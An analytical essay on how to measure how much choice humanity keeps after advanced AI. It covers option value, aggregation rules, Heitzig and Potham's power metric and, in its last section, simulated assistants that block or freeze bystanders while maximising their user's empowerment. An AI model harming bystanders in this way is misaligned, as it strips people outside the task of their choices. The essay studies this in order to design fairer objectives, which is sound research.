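# Whose options count when measuring humanity's retained choice

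## What retained choice is and why it matters who holds it

Retained choice is the range of futures that people can still bring about, which events and earlier decisions can narrow. Several philosophers, company heads and politicians have proposed it, in various wordings, as a sign that the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) has gone well, because humanity can still choose where to go next whatever else has happened. The proposal appeals to people who disagree about where humanity should go. But saying that humanity has kept its options open doesn't specify which of its more than eight billion members have kept theirs. These people hold different options and often want to use them against each other.

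### Options, waiting and lock-in

An option is an outcome that a person or group could bring about if they chose to, whether or not anyone wants it. A pensioner who could move to Lisbon has that option even if he never will. His neighbour, who wants to move there but cannot get a visa, does not have it.

The usual reason to keep an option nobody plans to use is that people may later learn something that makes them want it. Suppose a town can dam a valley now or a year from now. The dam will bring a net gain of 10 million if the valley is ordinary and a net loss of 6 million if it holds the region's only clean aquifer, and the two are equally likely. Building now is worth 2 million on average. If the town waits a year, a survey will show which kind of valley it is, and the town can build only if the valley is ordinary. If the delay reduces that gain by 1 million, waiting is worth half of 9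 million, or 4.5 million, on average. Waiting is worth more because the town can act on what the survey finds. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently worked out the general case in 1974. When one action is irreversible and better information is coming, a decision-maker who compares only average benefits will choose the irreversible action too often, even if they don't mind risk.

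The town in the example waits, learns and decides as one body. Large populations do not reliably work that way, because the people who learn something may not be the people who can act on it. This problem also underlies a common objection to relying on option value for the far future. The worst futures are likely to be those whose inhabitants are least able or least inclined to reflect and change course, so the option to do so would be missing where it was most needed.

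Lock-in is a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer change. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorted the catastrophes that would end humanity's prospects by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. After extinction nobody has options, so every method of counting gives the same answer. The answer is less clear for a dystopia. In a 2019 talk about the book, Ord described a world in chains, under a totalitarian regime bent on perpetuating itself, and said that only "a narrow range of terrible futures" would remain. That is true for the regime's subjects, but its rulers might have an enormous range of futures to choose from, including the end of the regime. Whether such a world has lost its options depends on whether the rulers' options count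 as humanity's.

### Humanity as a single chooser

Ord's larger argument depends on treating humanity as a single whole, which he openly does. In the talk, he observed that ethics mostly deals with what one person should do, and occasionally with what a nation should do. He proposed taking "the perspective of humanity", meaning all the generations together, and working out a "grand strategy" for it. The aim is to protect humanity's potential, everything the species might still achieve. Nick Bostrom had used the word "potential" in 2002, when he defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential.

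In the talk, Ord treats humanity as a single agent when he says that illness or war may upend individual lives, but "humanity's future is almost entirely within humanity's control". Both claims can be true only if the species has a kind of control that its members lack. In one sense it does. No single person can abolish nuclear weapons, but everybody acting together could. That sense is generous, though, because it credits humanity with options that exist only if billions of people coordinate.

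The philosopher William MacAskill makes keeping options open part of an explicit goal in his essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 7 January 2026). He uses the term for a halfway state in which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. Among the conditions that might let a society steer itself there, he lists "Preserving optionality, so a wide variety of futures remain possible". He illustrates the idea with a teenager who gets a good education before settling on a career and a party of lost travellers who climb to higher ground to see where they are. These examples involve one person and a group acting together, so they don't address how options are divided among people.

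MacAskill also borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, and suggests a counterpart for whole societies, such as material abundance and the ability to avoid war. Rawls's goods belong to persons, and much of his theory is about how to share them out. MacAskill's version loses that question, because a good that belongs to society as a whole has only one owner. He does consider individuals, since his provisional list includes decision-making processes that help people realise what they value. But in the line about optionality he doesn't specify who holds the options, and a wide variety of futures can remain possible for some people and not for others.

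The calls for human control that company and government leaders made on 30 November 2026 follow the same pattern. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future" must all survive the coming of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they would rather never build it than surrender that control. They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable such systems may become relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman also worry about concentrated power, and they credit commercial competition with helping to prevent it. But their proposed limits compare machines with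 people in general and include no test of how control is spread among people.

On the same day, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham appealed to other nations to adopt the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Unlike the others, Burnham also said who should hold that control. He said AI's future must be "shaped by elected governments serving the public". This is only a partial answer, because many people have no elected government and many who do are regularly outvoted.

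The singular suits the danger that Altman, Brockman and Burnham have in mind, because they are contrasting people with machines. But using the principle to measure success causes a problem, because a world in which a dozen people direct every AI system would still satisfy its wording.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) are more careful about who the chooser is. They define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not already a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. Anything that can set goals can have control, and they consider individuals, coordinated groups and humanity in turn. Control is therefore always relative to somebody, and one group may have it in a situation where another has lost it. They also count it as a failure of control when the members of a collective cannot come together to choose a goal. By that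 standard, humanity is a chooser only so far as some procedure lets its members settle on a goal and act on it. Without such a procedure, an action may be physically possible for humanity without being an option that anyone has.

### Putting a number on human agency

Trying to quantify retained choice raises the question of how it is distributed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) examines three permanent endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic means of regaining it. For disempowerment, Sienicki and Sienicki put effective human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence). The scale gives a direction but is not calibrated, and they write that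 it "leaves unresolved how influence is distributed among people" and which decisions people can still contest.

The omission is serious because a reading of 0.5 could describe a world in which everyone has lost half their influence, or one in which half the people have lost all of it. Those worlds call for different remedies. Sienicki and Sienicki leave the matter to whoever turns the scale into an assessment, and they note that any verdict of disempowerment involves a judgement about whose interests are represented.

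Sienicki and Sienicki also measure the level of agency separately from the probability that people avoid permanently losing it. A low figure on the scale describes one moment and does not show that the loss is permanent, since people with the same low figure may be able to recover their agency in one world but not in another.

### Counting in bits

Other researchers count options in bits, the unit of information theory. A free choice between two outcomes is 1 bit, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds 1 bit, so four outcomes make 2 bits and just over a billion make 30.

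Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures, in bits, how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Someone in front of a panel with four buttons, each of which reliably produces a different result, has 2 bits of empowerment. If the wires are cut, that person has 0 bits, however many buttons there are.

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham object that empowerment in this sense has no clear connection to reaching goals. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they replace it with individual power, the effective number of goals a person can attain, also expressed in bits. If a person can choose among four certain outcomes, both measures give 2 bits. The measures can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a player may toss either of two coins, and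 each coin leads to its own pair of outcomes. The choice of coin determines which pair the outcome comes from, so empowerment is 1 bit. But the player cannot guarantee any of the four outcomes, because the best available chance of each is one half. Under the setting Heitzig and Potham recommend, four half chances count as much as one certain outcome. A person with one certain outcome has no choice, so individual power is 0 bits.

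Heitzig and Potham's measure also uses a model of how people actually behave, so an option that a person is unlikely to find or carry out properly counts for less than it would for a perfect reasoner. They argue that human goals change and that outsiders cannot identify them reliably, so they count all the goals a person might have instead of trying to work out what the person really wants. As a result, the measure ignores how much the options are worth, and a free choice among four ice creams counts for 2 bits, the same as a free choice among four careers.

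### Two worlds of ten people

Two small imaginary worlds make the problem of distribution concrete. Each has ten inhabitants, and everyone who picks an outcome gets it for certain.

| World | Who | Outcomes open to each | Individual power of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten people | 4 | 2 bits |
| B | One person | About a billion | 30 bits |
| B | The other nine | 1 | 0 bits |

The nine people with 0 bits have only one outcome open to them, whatever they do. They may still have good food and long lives.

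We can't say which world has kept more choice until somebody picks an aggregation rule, the formula that turns many people's options into one figure. Someone who pictures humanity as a single chooser will count the futures still within somebody's reach, and World B then seems very rich in choice. Someone who pictures ten people will look at the same facts and see that nine of the ten have no choice left.

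Choosing the formula involves an ethical judgement as well as a mathematical one. In an earlier version of their work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham state that they do not want an AI system to concentrate power in the hands of a few, and they choose their formula accordingly. Someone with a different aim could apply another formula to the same bits.

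Measuring retained choice requires deciding who counts, as well as choosing a rule. If World B's official statistics cover only citizens, and the nine are not citizens, the average person in World B would appear to have a billion futures to choose from. Ord includes future generations in humanity, whereas an elected government answers to today's voters.

The choice of unit can affect the result as much as the rule does, and it is easier to overlook. If we count outcomes, giving the powerful person in World B a second billion outcomes far outweighs anything that could happen to the other nine people. If we count bits, the same change adds exactly 1, as much as giving one of the nine a second outcome to choose from. Reporting bits therefore assumes that extra options matter less to people who already have many.

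People's options can also conflict. Suppose one of the four outcomes open to each person in World A is to live alone in the only house on the lake. Any one of the ten could have it if the others chose something else, but if two of them want it, at least one is no longer certain to get it. Counting each person's options separately would count the house ten times. Heitzig and Potham handle such conflicts by averaging over what everyone else might be trying to do, so each person's chance of getting the house falls as the number of possible rivals rises. Another measure might count only combinations of choices that all ten could carry out at once.

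Finally, a measure needs a span of time. The powerful person in World B might hand options back to the other nine next year, or might found a line of rulers whom nobody can remove, and a count taken today would be the same in both cases. Heitzig and Potham add up power over all future moments, with a discount that gives distant options less weight than near ones. A steep discount would suit a planner who cares mainly about people now alive, but it would give almost no weight to the millions of future generations whose prospects Ord wants to protect.

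## Combining many people's options into one number

People who agree on the unit, on who counts and on when to count could still disagree about which of two worlds retains more choice. In World A, ten people can each choose among four outcomes. In World B, one person can choose among about a billion outcomes, and the other nine have one each. The obvious rules for combining people's options rank these worlds in opposite orders.

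| Rule | World A | World B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total options | 40 | about a billion | B |
| Total bits | 20 | 30 | B |
| Mean bits | 2 | 3 | B |
| Median bits | 2 | 0 | A |
| Minimum bits | 2 | 0 | A |
| Options common to everyone | 0 to 4 | 0 or 1 | depends on overlap |

Adding up options favours World B most. World B would come out ahead even if the powerful person had only 32 outcomes instead of a billion, because 32 plus one for each of the other nine people makes 41.

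Adding up bits makes it harder for the powerful person to put World B ahead. It is equivalent to multiplying the option counts, so the total reflects how many combinations of choices the ten people could make together if nobody's choice interfered with anyone else's. World A has about a million such combinations and World B has about a billion, so World B ranks higher. It would do so whenever the powerful person had more than a million outcomes. The mean gives the same ranking as the total if the two worlds have the same number of people.

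Giving the powerful person more outcomes cannot raise World B's median or minimum, but both rules can miss people's losses. If four of the ten people in World A lost every choice, the median would stay at 2 bits. If one person lost every choice, the minimum would drop to 0, and nothing that happened to the other nine could then change it.

The number of options common to everyone depends on what the outcomes are. If all ten people in World A can live in any of the same four towns, they have four options in common. If each person can choose only among four trades practised in their own family, and no two families share a trade, they have no options in common. The people in World B can have at most one option in common, because nine of them have only one outcome each.

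### Why economists ended up counting

Since the 1990s, economists have tried to derive rules of this kind from principles instead of choosing them by intuition. They describe a society as a list of sets, one per person, where each set contains the outcomes that person could choose. To rank these lists, they first need a way to compare one person's set with another's.

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed in 1990 that counting options is the only way to rank sets of options by freedom that meets three conditions. First, any two people with a single option each are equally free, whatever the options are. Second, having two options is better than having just one of them. Third, adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which set ranks higher. Suppose one person can have only tea and another only coffee. They are equally free, and they remain so if both can also have water.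 Swapping one drink at a time in this way shows that all pairs of drinks are equal, and so are all sets of three. The second and third conditions then put every set of three above every pair.

Each condition ignores some information about the options. Someone whose only option is prison is rated as free as someone whose only option is a palace. Three identical flats in one building count as more choice than a flat and a farm. A dreadful extra option counts as a gain, unless we exclude such options from the start. In *The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality* (a 1995 working paper, published as a journal article in 1998), Ok and Kranich exclude them by assuming that every option is desirable in some way. They still regard counting's major shortcoming as its failure to take essentially any account of what people prefer.

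They used it anyway, because better rankings of individual option sets make it hard to say what makes a distribution more equal. For incomes, economists rely on a principle, dating back to Hugh Dalton in 1920, that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality as long as the two don't change places. To apply this to options, we have to know who is richer in options. Ok (1997), in *On opportunity inequality measurement*, concluded that it is "essentially impossible" to extend Dalton's principle to options unless we are content to count them.

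An example from the working paper, here with invented jobs, shows what goes wrong. One person's only option is a university place. A second person can take a factory job or a farm job, and everyone prefers the university place to either job. If we count options, the second person is richer. An equalising transfer therefore gives the first person one of the jobs as well, say the factory job. The second person also keeps that job, so the method assumes that two people can hold the same option. Each person now has two options, and if each then gains the option that only the other has, both end up with all three.

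Suppose instead that we rank people by how many options they have and break ties by their best option. The same transfer leaves both people with two options, but the student now ranks higher because the student's best option is better. Dalton's principle forbids transfers that reverse the ranking in this way. Offering the farm job instead has the same effect. No permitted transfer exists, so full equality is out of reach, even though the people and the jobs are the same as before. Ok and Kranich called this "very troubling".

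*Ranking Opportunity Profiles through Dependent Evaluation of Policies* (Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester, 2011) summarises Ok's conclusion as saying that counting is the only complete ranking of option sets that fits the transfer principle together with some other basic requirements of equality. A complete ranking can compare any two sets, and an incomplete one can avoid the problem. For example, many economists call one person better off than another only if they have every option the other has. But this ranking cannot compare the student and the worker. It may not even be able to compare the powerful person in World B with the other nine, if the single outcome open to each of the nine is something the powerful person could not choose.

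Weymark (2001), in *Generalized Gini Indices of Equality of Opportunity*, formulated a transfer principle for option sets. From it he derived a family of rankings modelled on the Gini index of income inequality, which weights people by their income rank.

### Equality or amount of choice

Once economists could compare individuals' option sets, they could rank whole distributions of them. For two people, Kranich (1996), in *Equitable opportunities*, derived a rule that depends only on the difference between the sizes of their option sets, and then extended the approach to any number of people. The difference is zero whether both people have four options or both have one. The rule therefore can't measure retained choice on its own, since a world where everyone had only one option left would get the best possible score.

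Ok and Kranich went further for the two-person case and proved a version of the central theorem of income inequality. One distribution of options can be reached from another by a series of equalising transfers exactly when it ranks higher on their counterpart of the Lorenz curve, the standard tool for comparing income distributions, and exactly when every inequality-averse welfare function ranks it higher. But their basic ranking compares only distributions that draw on the same overall pool of options. If one person has option a and another has a and b, the ranking doesn't determine whether the distribution becomes less equal when the second person also gains c. They had to add a separate axiom to get the obvious answer that it does.

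Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester give a formula for three people that covers many of the counting rules. The score is the number of options held by the person with the fewest, plus v times the number held by the person in the middle, plus w times the number held by the person with the most. The weights must satisfy w ≤ v ≤ 1 and v + w ≥ −1. Setting both weights to 1 gives total options, and setting both to 0 gives the minimum. Setting v to 0 and w to −1 gives Kranich's gap, with a minus sign so that smaller gaps score higher.

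Compromises between these rules are fragile, as three-person versions of Worlds A and B show. In World A, each person has four options. In World B, two people have one option each and the third has about a billion. World B scores higher whenever w exceeds about six billionths, so anyone who counts options and wants World A to rank higher must give the person with the most options essentially no positive weight. Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester instead propose weighting each person's percentage share of all options, with more weight for people who have fewer. This favours World A, but the shares are the same whether everyone has four options or forty.

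Another group of rules starts from the options people have in common. Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Herrero and Nieto (1995), in *Ranking Social Decisions without Individual Preferences on the Basis of Opportunities*, studied rules that first compare how many options are available to every member of society and use other criteria only to break ties. They returned to the idea in *Ranking opportunity profiles on the basis of the common opportunities* (1998). Arlegi and Nieto (1998), in *Equality of Opportunities*, identified when a ranking can rely on only the number of common options and the gap between people's totals. They showed that, under some conditions, the only way to settle conflicts between these two measures is to give one absolute priority.

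Counting only the options everyone has protects people whose lack of choice would be hidden by an average. But if one isolated villager lacks an option, it drops out of the count for all eight billion people. This method also undervalues variety. The ten people in World A with their separate family trades score zero, although each has as much choice as people who share the same four towns. Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester's softer version gives an option less weight the fewer people have it, instead of dropping it.

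All these rules also require someone to list and compare people's options. Peragine (1998), in *Measuring and Implementing Equality of Opportunity for Income*, considered the direct approach correct in principle but thought this requirement made it unlikely to be useful in practice. Peragine instead used the average incomes of people who start from the same circumstances.

### How much power one person has

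Heitzig and Potham approach the same problem from the side of AI. They want a score that an AI system could try to raise, so their rule has to handle chance, delay and human error as well as simple lists of options. It works in two stages, the first of which gives each person a figure for individual power, I:

I = log₂ (sum over all possible goals of C^ζ)

C is the person's chance of attaining a goal, reduced for delay. If the goal is already met, C is 1. Otherwise C is its own average value one step later, multiplied by a discount factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, a goal that someone has an even chance of reaching in exactly two steps has a C of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.4. Heitzig and Potham start from six axioms that leave C's exact form open, and they say they pragmatically chose the simplest form.

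Seven requirements govern how the values of C combine into I. Power depends only on how attainable goals are, not on which goals they are. Making any goal more attainable increases power. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which situation gives more power. Adding a goal the person can't reach changes nothing. Delaying everything by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of situations. Concentrating attainability on goals that are already more attainable increases power, so a choice between two certainties gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. If someone faces two unrelated situations at once, the bits from each add up.

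Together these requirements produce the formula, with the exponent ζ (zeta) above 1. For a person in World A, C is 1 for each of four outcomes, so the sum is 4 and I is 2 bits, whatever ζ is.

Heitzig and Potham recommend setting ζ to 2, partly for symmetry. If a four-sided die decides someone's fate, C is ¼ for each of the four outcomes, the squares add up to ¼, and I is −2 bits. This is the opposite of the 2 bits that a free choice among the same outcomes would give. I can be negative here because only the final outcomes count as goals. In their general model, some possible goal is always already met, which keeps I at 0 or above.

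When the outcomes are certain, I is the logarithm of a count, so it has the same weaknesses as counting. The requirement that only attainability matters has the same effect as Pattanaik and Xu's condition that all single options are equal.

### From individual power to a population score

The second stage combines everyone's I into a score for the population, P:

P = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−ξ × I))

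The parameter ξ (xi) sets the degree of inequality aversion. When ξ is 1 and outcomes are certain, 2^(−I) equals 1 divided by the number of outcomes available to the person. Someone with one outcome adds 1 to the sum, someone with two adds ½, and someone with a billion adds almost nothing. The sum is a kind of total disempowerment, and P rises as it shrinks.

In World A the sum is 10 × ¼, or 2.5, so P is about −1.32. In World B the nine people without a choice add 9 and the powerful person adds a billionth, so P is about −3.17 and World A ranks higher. Both scores are negative because the sums are above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest reading such scores as amounts of disempowerment with a minus sign.

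They derive the formula from nine axioms:

- Individualism: P depends only on each person's individual power. Groups have no separate standing, although a footnote mentions that one could give them some.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who has which level of power.
- Monotonicity: P rises whenever anyone's power rises, and does so without jumps.
- Independence: a person with the same power in two situations has no effect on which situation ranks higher.
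- Disempowerment focus: adding a person of unlimited power leaves P unchanged.
- Delay invariance: delaying everyone's goals by the same factor doesn't change the ranking.
- Inequality aversion: moving bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, provided they don't change places.
- Limited trade-off: when two people are equally powerful, some losses to one are so large that no gain to the other can make up for them.
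- Additivity for one person: if a single person faces two unrelated situations, their scores add up.

The first five axioms imply that P depends on a sum in which each person contributes separately. A common delay removes the same number of bits from everyone, so delay invariance requires that such a shift leave the ranking unchanged. Only three kinds of contribution allow this: 2^(ξ × I), I, and −2^(−ξ × I). When ξ = 1, summing the first gives total options, summing the second gives total bits, and summing the third gives Heitzig and Potham's rule.

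Heitzig and Potham use either inequality aversion or limited trade-off in their proof to rule out total options and total bits, but the disempowerment focus alone is enough. A person of unlimited power would make either total infinite, while this axiom requires that such a person make no difference. So anyone who accepts this axiom, the other early axioms and delay invariance must also accept inequality aversion. Someone who thinks one person's immense power is worth something to humanity as a whole should reject the disempowerment focus. Heitzig and Potham defend it by saying that their main worry is disempowerment.

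The inequality axiom is about transfers of bits rather than options, which lets Heitzig and Potham avoid the difficulty that Ok found. Bits, like money, can be transferred in any amount. In practice, though, people gain and lose particular options, and a transfer that is equal in bits can be very unequal in options. Moving 1 bit from the powerful person in World B to one of the other nine would remove half a billion outcomes and create one. Total options would fall sharply, but P would rise from −3.17 to about −3.09.

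### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham derive a corollary from their formula about how strongly the rule protects someone who has very little power. Suppose a person with just two outcomes, or 1 bit, loses one and drops to 0 bits, while k other people who also started at 1 bit gain power. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains to the others, however large, can make up for the loss.

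We can prove this by comparing the sum before and after the change. Before, each of the k + 1 people adds 2^(−ξ), and the condition on k ensures that together they add at most 1. Afterwards, the person who lost the choice adds 1 alone and everyone else still adds a positive amount, so the sum is larger and P is smaller.

With ξ at 1, k can be at most 1, so the guarantee holds against one other person but fails against two. Three people with two outcomes each add 1.5 to the sum. If one of them loses their last choice and the other two rise to five outcomes each, their total falls to 1.4, which counts as an improvement. In a group of ten people with two outcomes each, taking one person's last choice counts as an improvement even if the other nine rise only to three outcomes each, since the sum falls from 5 to 4.

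Raising ξ protects one person's last choice against gains to more people. A value of 2 covers gains to three others, a value of 3 covers seven, and covering everyone else alive takes a value of about 33. At that value, a world where everyone has two outcomes scores higher than one where a single person has one outcome and everyone else has a billion.

Heitzig and Potham concede that this degree of inequality aversion might seem extreme. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that each person should have some small area of choice that society can't override for the sake of others.

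The defence fits their formula only in part. If we redo the proof with everyone starting at 30 bits instead of 1, every term shrinks by the same factor and the result is unchanged. So with ξ at 1, when two people have a billion outcomes each, no gain to one can justify cutting the other's to half a billion. A minimal right would protect each person's last few options and allow the rest to be traded for other people's gains. The formula doesn't make this distinction, because delay invariance makes it treat the loss of a given number of bits the same way at every level.

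Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version of the metric uses the same sum over people. They chose its form because economists who study inequality commonly use such functions, and they set ξ to 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. The 2026 version derives the form from axioms and leaves ξ open. The 2025 version also raises the sum to a power slightly above 1 and negates the result, instead of taking a logarithm, to discourage trade-offs over time. With the exponent of 1.1 that they used in an experiment, World A scores about −2.7 and World B about −11.2. World A still ranks higher because both versions give a larger sum a lower score.

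A footnote in the 2025 paper shows that the rule is quite permissive about small losses among people who have plenty of options. If someone with 20 options loses one, two extra options for another person with 20, or five for a person with 40, make up for it. The rule strongly protects people only against losing a large share of their options.

### Dividing resources

An AI system that followed this rule would often have to divide resources such as money or land, rather than power itself. Heitzig and Potham consider splitting a fixed amount of a resource between two people, where a share of size m gives its holder f(m) bits. The system will prefer an equal split if each extra unit of the resource brings no more bits than the one before. They think it is plausible that each unit brings the same number of bits when the resource is money that people use to pay others to make independent choices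 on their behalf.

The result can fail when returns are increasing. Suppose two people are stranded on an island with enough money for one boat ticket. If they split it evenly, neither can leave, so both have 0 bits and the sum is 2. If one of them gets all the money, that person can choose between staying and leaving, which is 1 bit, and the sum falls to 1.5. A lower sum is better under the rule, so it favours giving everything to one person, whatever the value of ξ. Most people would probably agree, though they might want to draw lots to decide who gets the money.

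Increasing returns favor concentration only in some cases. Suppose two people share one unit, each person's power is the square of the amount they receive, and ξ is 1. An equal split gives a sum of about 1.68, and giving everything to one person gives 1.5. A lower sum means a higher score, so concentration scores higher. With two units, the sums are 1 and about 1.06, so the equal split scores higher. In general, the equal split scores highest as long as 2^(−ξ × f(m)) falls more and more slowly as m grows. A larger ξ makes this condition easier to meet.

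The argument for equal shares therefore depends on how power grows with resources, as well as on the rule. If large holdings of some resource give their owners much more than proportional power, a system following a rule designed to prevent concentration could have a reason to concentrate that resource.

### What anonymity and the choice of ξ assume

Anonymity seems the least controversial of the axioms, since it prevents anyone from giving a ruler's options extra weight. But it also means that P ignores who lost what. Suppose Ana has four outcomes and Ben has one, and then they change places. P stays the same, although Ana has lost nearly all her choice. This is awkward for a measure of *retained* choice, because "retained" suggests that people have kept something they had before.

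Anonymity also limits what the rule can do for individual rights. Say Ana has two outcomes and Ben has one. Someone then leaves Ana with one outcome, and so no choice, and gives Ben four. Under anonymity, the result is as good as if Ana had gone up to four and Ben had stayed at one, which is an improvement under any rule that rises with each person's power. Raising ξ can't prevent this. The corollary doesn't cover this case because it assumes that everyone who gains already has at least as much as the person who loses. Protecting a right that belongs to Ana in particular would require a separate constraint, outside the score, on what anyone may do.

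Raising ξ moves the rule from the mean toward the minimum. Suppose all ten people in World B had the same number of bits. To keep the world's actual score, each would need about 2.7 bits when ξ is 0.01, which is close to the mean of 3. They would need 1.3 bits when ξ is 0.1, and only 0.15 when ξ is 1. The figure for World A is 2 bits at every setting, so World B ranks higher only when ξ is below about 0.046.

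Every value of ξ above zero satisfies all nine axioms. Someone could accept the whole derivation, including inequality aversion, and still rank a world with one chooser above a world with ten. Heitzig and Potham call ξ a normative parameter, and the ranking depends on the ethical judgement used to set it.

Someone must also decide what counts as a separate goal before applying the formula. Heitzig and Potham warn that the list of goals can distort the measure, by accident or through manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others. As one alternative, they suggest treating every possible state in the AI system's model of the world as a goal. The result then depends on how finely the model divides up the world.

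Suppose the model records that each of the nine people without a choice in World B can sleep in any of four beds. Each now has 2 bits. With ξ at 1, the sum falls from 9 to 2.25 and World B's score rises to −1.17, just above World A's −1.32. If the model also gives everyone in World A a choice of four beds, each person there has 16 outcomes, and World A leads again with a score of 0.68.

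## AI assistants that count only their user's options

A rule for combining people's options protects only the people whose options it includes. Most research on AI assistants that widen people's options has counted only the user's options and tested the assistant with nobody else affected. In practice, other people are usually present. For example, a hospital robot that helps a nurse also works among patients, visitors and other staff. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens to these other people, whom they call bystanders, in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, since revised as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

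### What counts as disempowering a bystander

Yang and colleagues estimate a person's empowerment by simulation. For each move the person could make, the program simulates that move, has everyone move at random for a few steps, and records where the person ends up. If the first move strongly affects the end position, the person has high empowerment. Someone boxed in on every side stays on the same square whatever they try, so they have no empowerment.

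Bystander disempowerment is how much lower a bystander's empowerment is than it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Empowerment is added up over time, with later moments counting for less. A bystander whose influence grows therefore still counts as disempowered if it would have grown more under the reference assistant.

A theorem in the revised version gives a condition under which disempowerment must occur. It concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment by at least some amount and lower the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how many more of these actions the trained assistant takes than the reference assistant does, again with later ones counting for less. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. The bystander ends up disempowered whenever

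η × δ > ε.

Suppose each trade-off action takes at least 0.5 bits from the bystander, and the trained assistant performs four more of these actions. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits. If the assistant's other behaviour gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander must end up worse off.

The theorem doesn't predict how often an assistant will choose trade-off actions, and the size of the user's gain doesn't appear in the inequality. But that gain explains why an assistant would choose such actions. They raise the only score it is trying to raise, and the bystander's loss doesn't lower that score. Yang and colleagues identify bottlenecks as one source of trade-offs. For example, if an assistant can give the user more room by closing a passage that the bystander needs, doing so is a trade-off action.

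### The Disempower-Grid experiments

Yang and colleagues built a set of small simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each is a grid of squares with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two people earn rewards by walking to their goals. Each person's reward is independent of the other's, and both can stand on the same goal square, so they aren't competing. Neither person can move the boxes.

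The weakest assistant has a body and can only push boxes next to it. Another can also pull them. A third has no body and can move any box on the grid, and a fourth can also freeze the bystander for four time steps.

In the first version of the study, Yang and colleagues tried each assistant on a hand-designed grid, using four measures of the user's influence or choice as its objective. The bystander lost influence every time. On one grid, the assistant pushed a box into a hallway, trapping the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, or pulled the box back afterwards, but it did neither. The assistant that could only push helped its user less but harmed the bystander about as much, so a weaker assistant is not necessarily safer for everyone else.

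The assistant that could freeze people did so more often as training went on. Freezing went along with higher empowerment for the user, which was all the objective measured. The assistant received no separate reward for immobilising the bystander.

The researchers then moved the goals and keys around the hallway grid to make 110 variations. An assistant maximising the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the assistant couldn't push the box into the position that blocked it. The harm persisted when the user and the bystander had different goals, which suggests that it came from the layout and not from a conflict between their goals.

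The revised study is broader, with 400 generated layouts on 5×5 grids and four levels of assistant capability. It also compares an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal to one that knows the goal and maximises the user's chance of reaching it. The rate of bystander disempowerment ranged from 27% to 96%, depending on the objective and the assistant's capability. Knowing the user's goal therefore does not remove the problem, because an assistant can know it and still give no weight to anyone else.

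Some assistants reduced bystanders' influence by blocking their path or freezing them, and others left them trapped. Leaving someone trapped can count as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which sometimes frees a person by accident. An assistant that never frees the bystander can therefore leave them worse off than the baseline would. Someone who thinks that an assistant owes bystanders only non-interference would want a different baseline, and would probably get lower rates of disempowerment.

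The rates also depend on how the layouts were made. The program that generates them looks for a starting square where boxes can trap the user, and it places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest route. Moving boxes can therefore help the user a lot and harm the bystander a lot. This is a sensible way to study the harm, but the percentages don't measure how often it would happen in a home or a hospital.

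Several other simplifications affect the results, and not all in the same direction. The measure covers only the next three steps, so it can miss a blocked route further away. The simulation has one bystander, but a hospital robot might affect dozens of people. The simulated people follow fixed route-planning rules and do not adapt to the assistant, whereas a real bystander could complain, ask the nurse to call the robot off, or push the box back.

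### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's options too. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment and tested it on the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. They expected this to be an incomplete fix, but it worked better than that. The bystander's empowerment rose during training in 52% of the layouts, with no significant effect in the other 48%.

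Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower than with the original assistant, while the bystander's was significantly higher. In the first version of the study, Yang and colleagues treat the user's loss as a serious drawback, because helping the user is the assistant's job. In the revised version, they add that an assistant that accepts this loss may be better aligned with the values of society as a whole. They leave open whose interests the assistant should serve.

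A plain sum also protects the bystander less than these results might suggest. Suppose the user and the bystander have 1 bit each, and the assistant can raise the user to 3 bits by reducing the bystander to 0. The total rises from 2 to 3, so under a plain sum the assistant should do it. The inequality-averse rule of Heitzig and Potham, with ξ at 1, would forbid it no matter how much the user gained.

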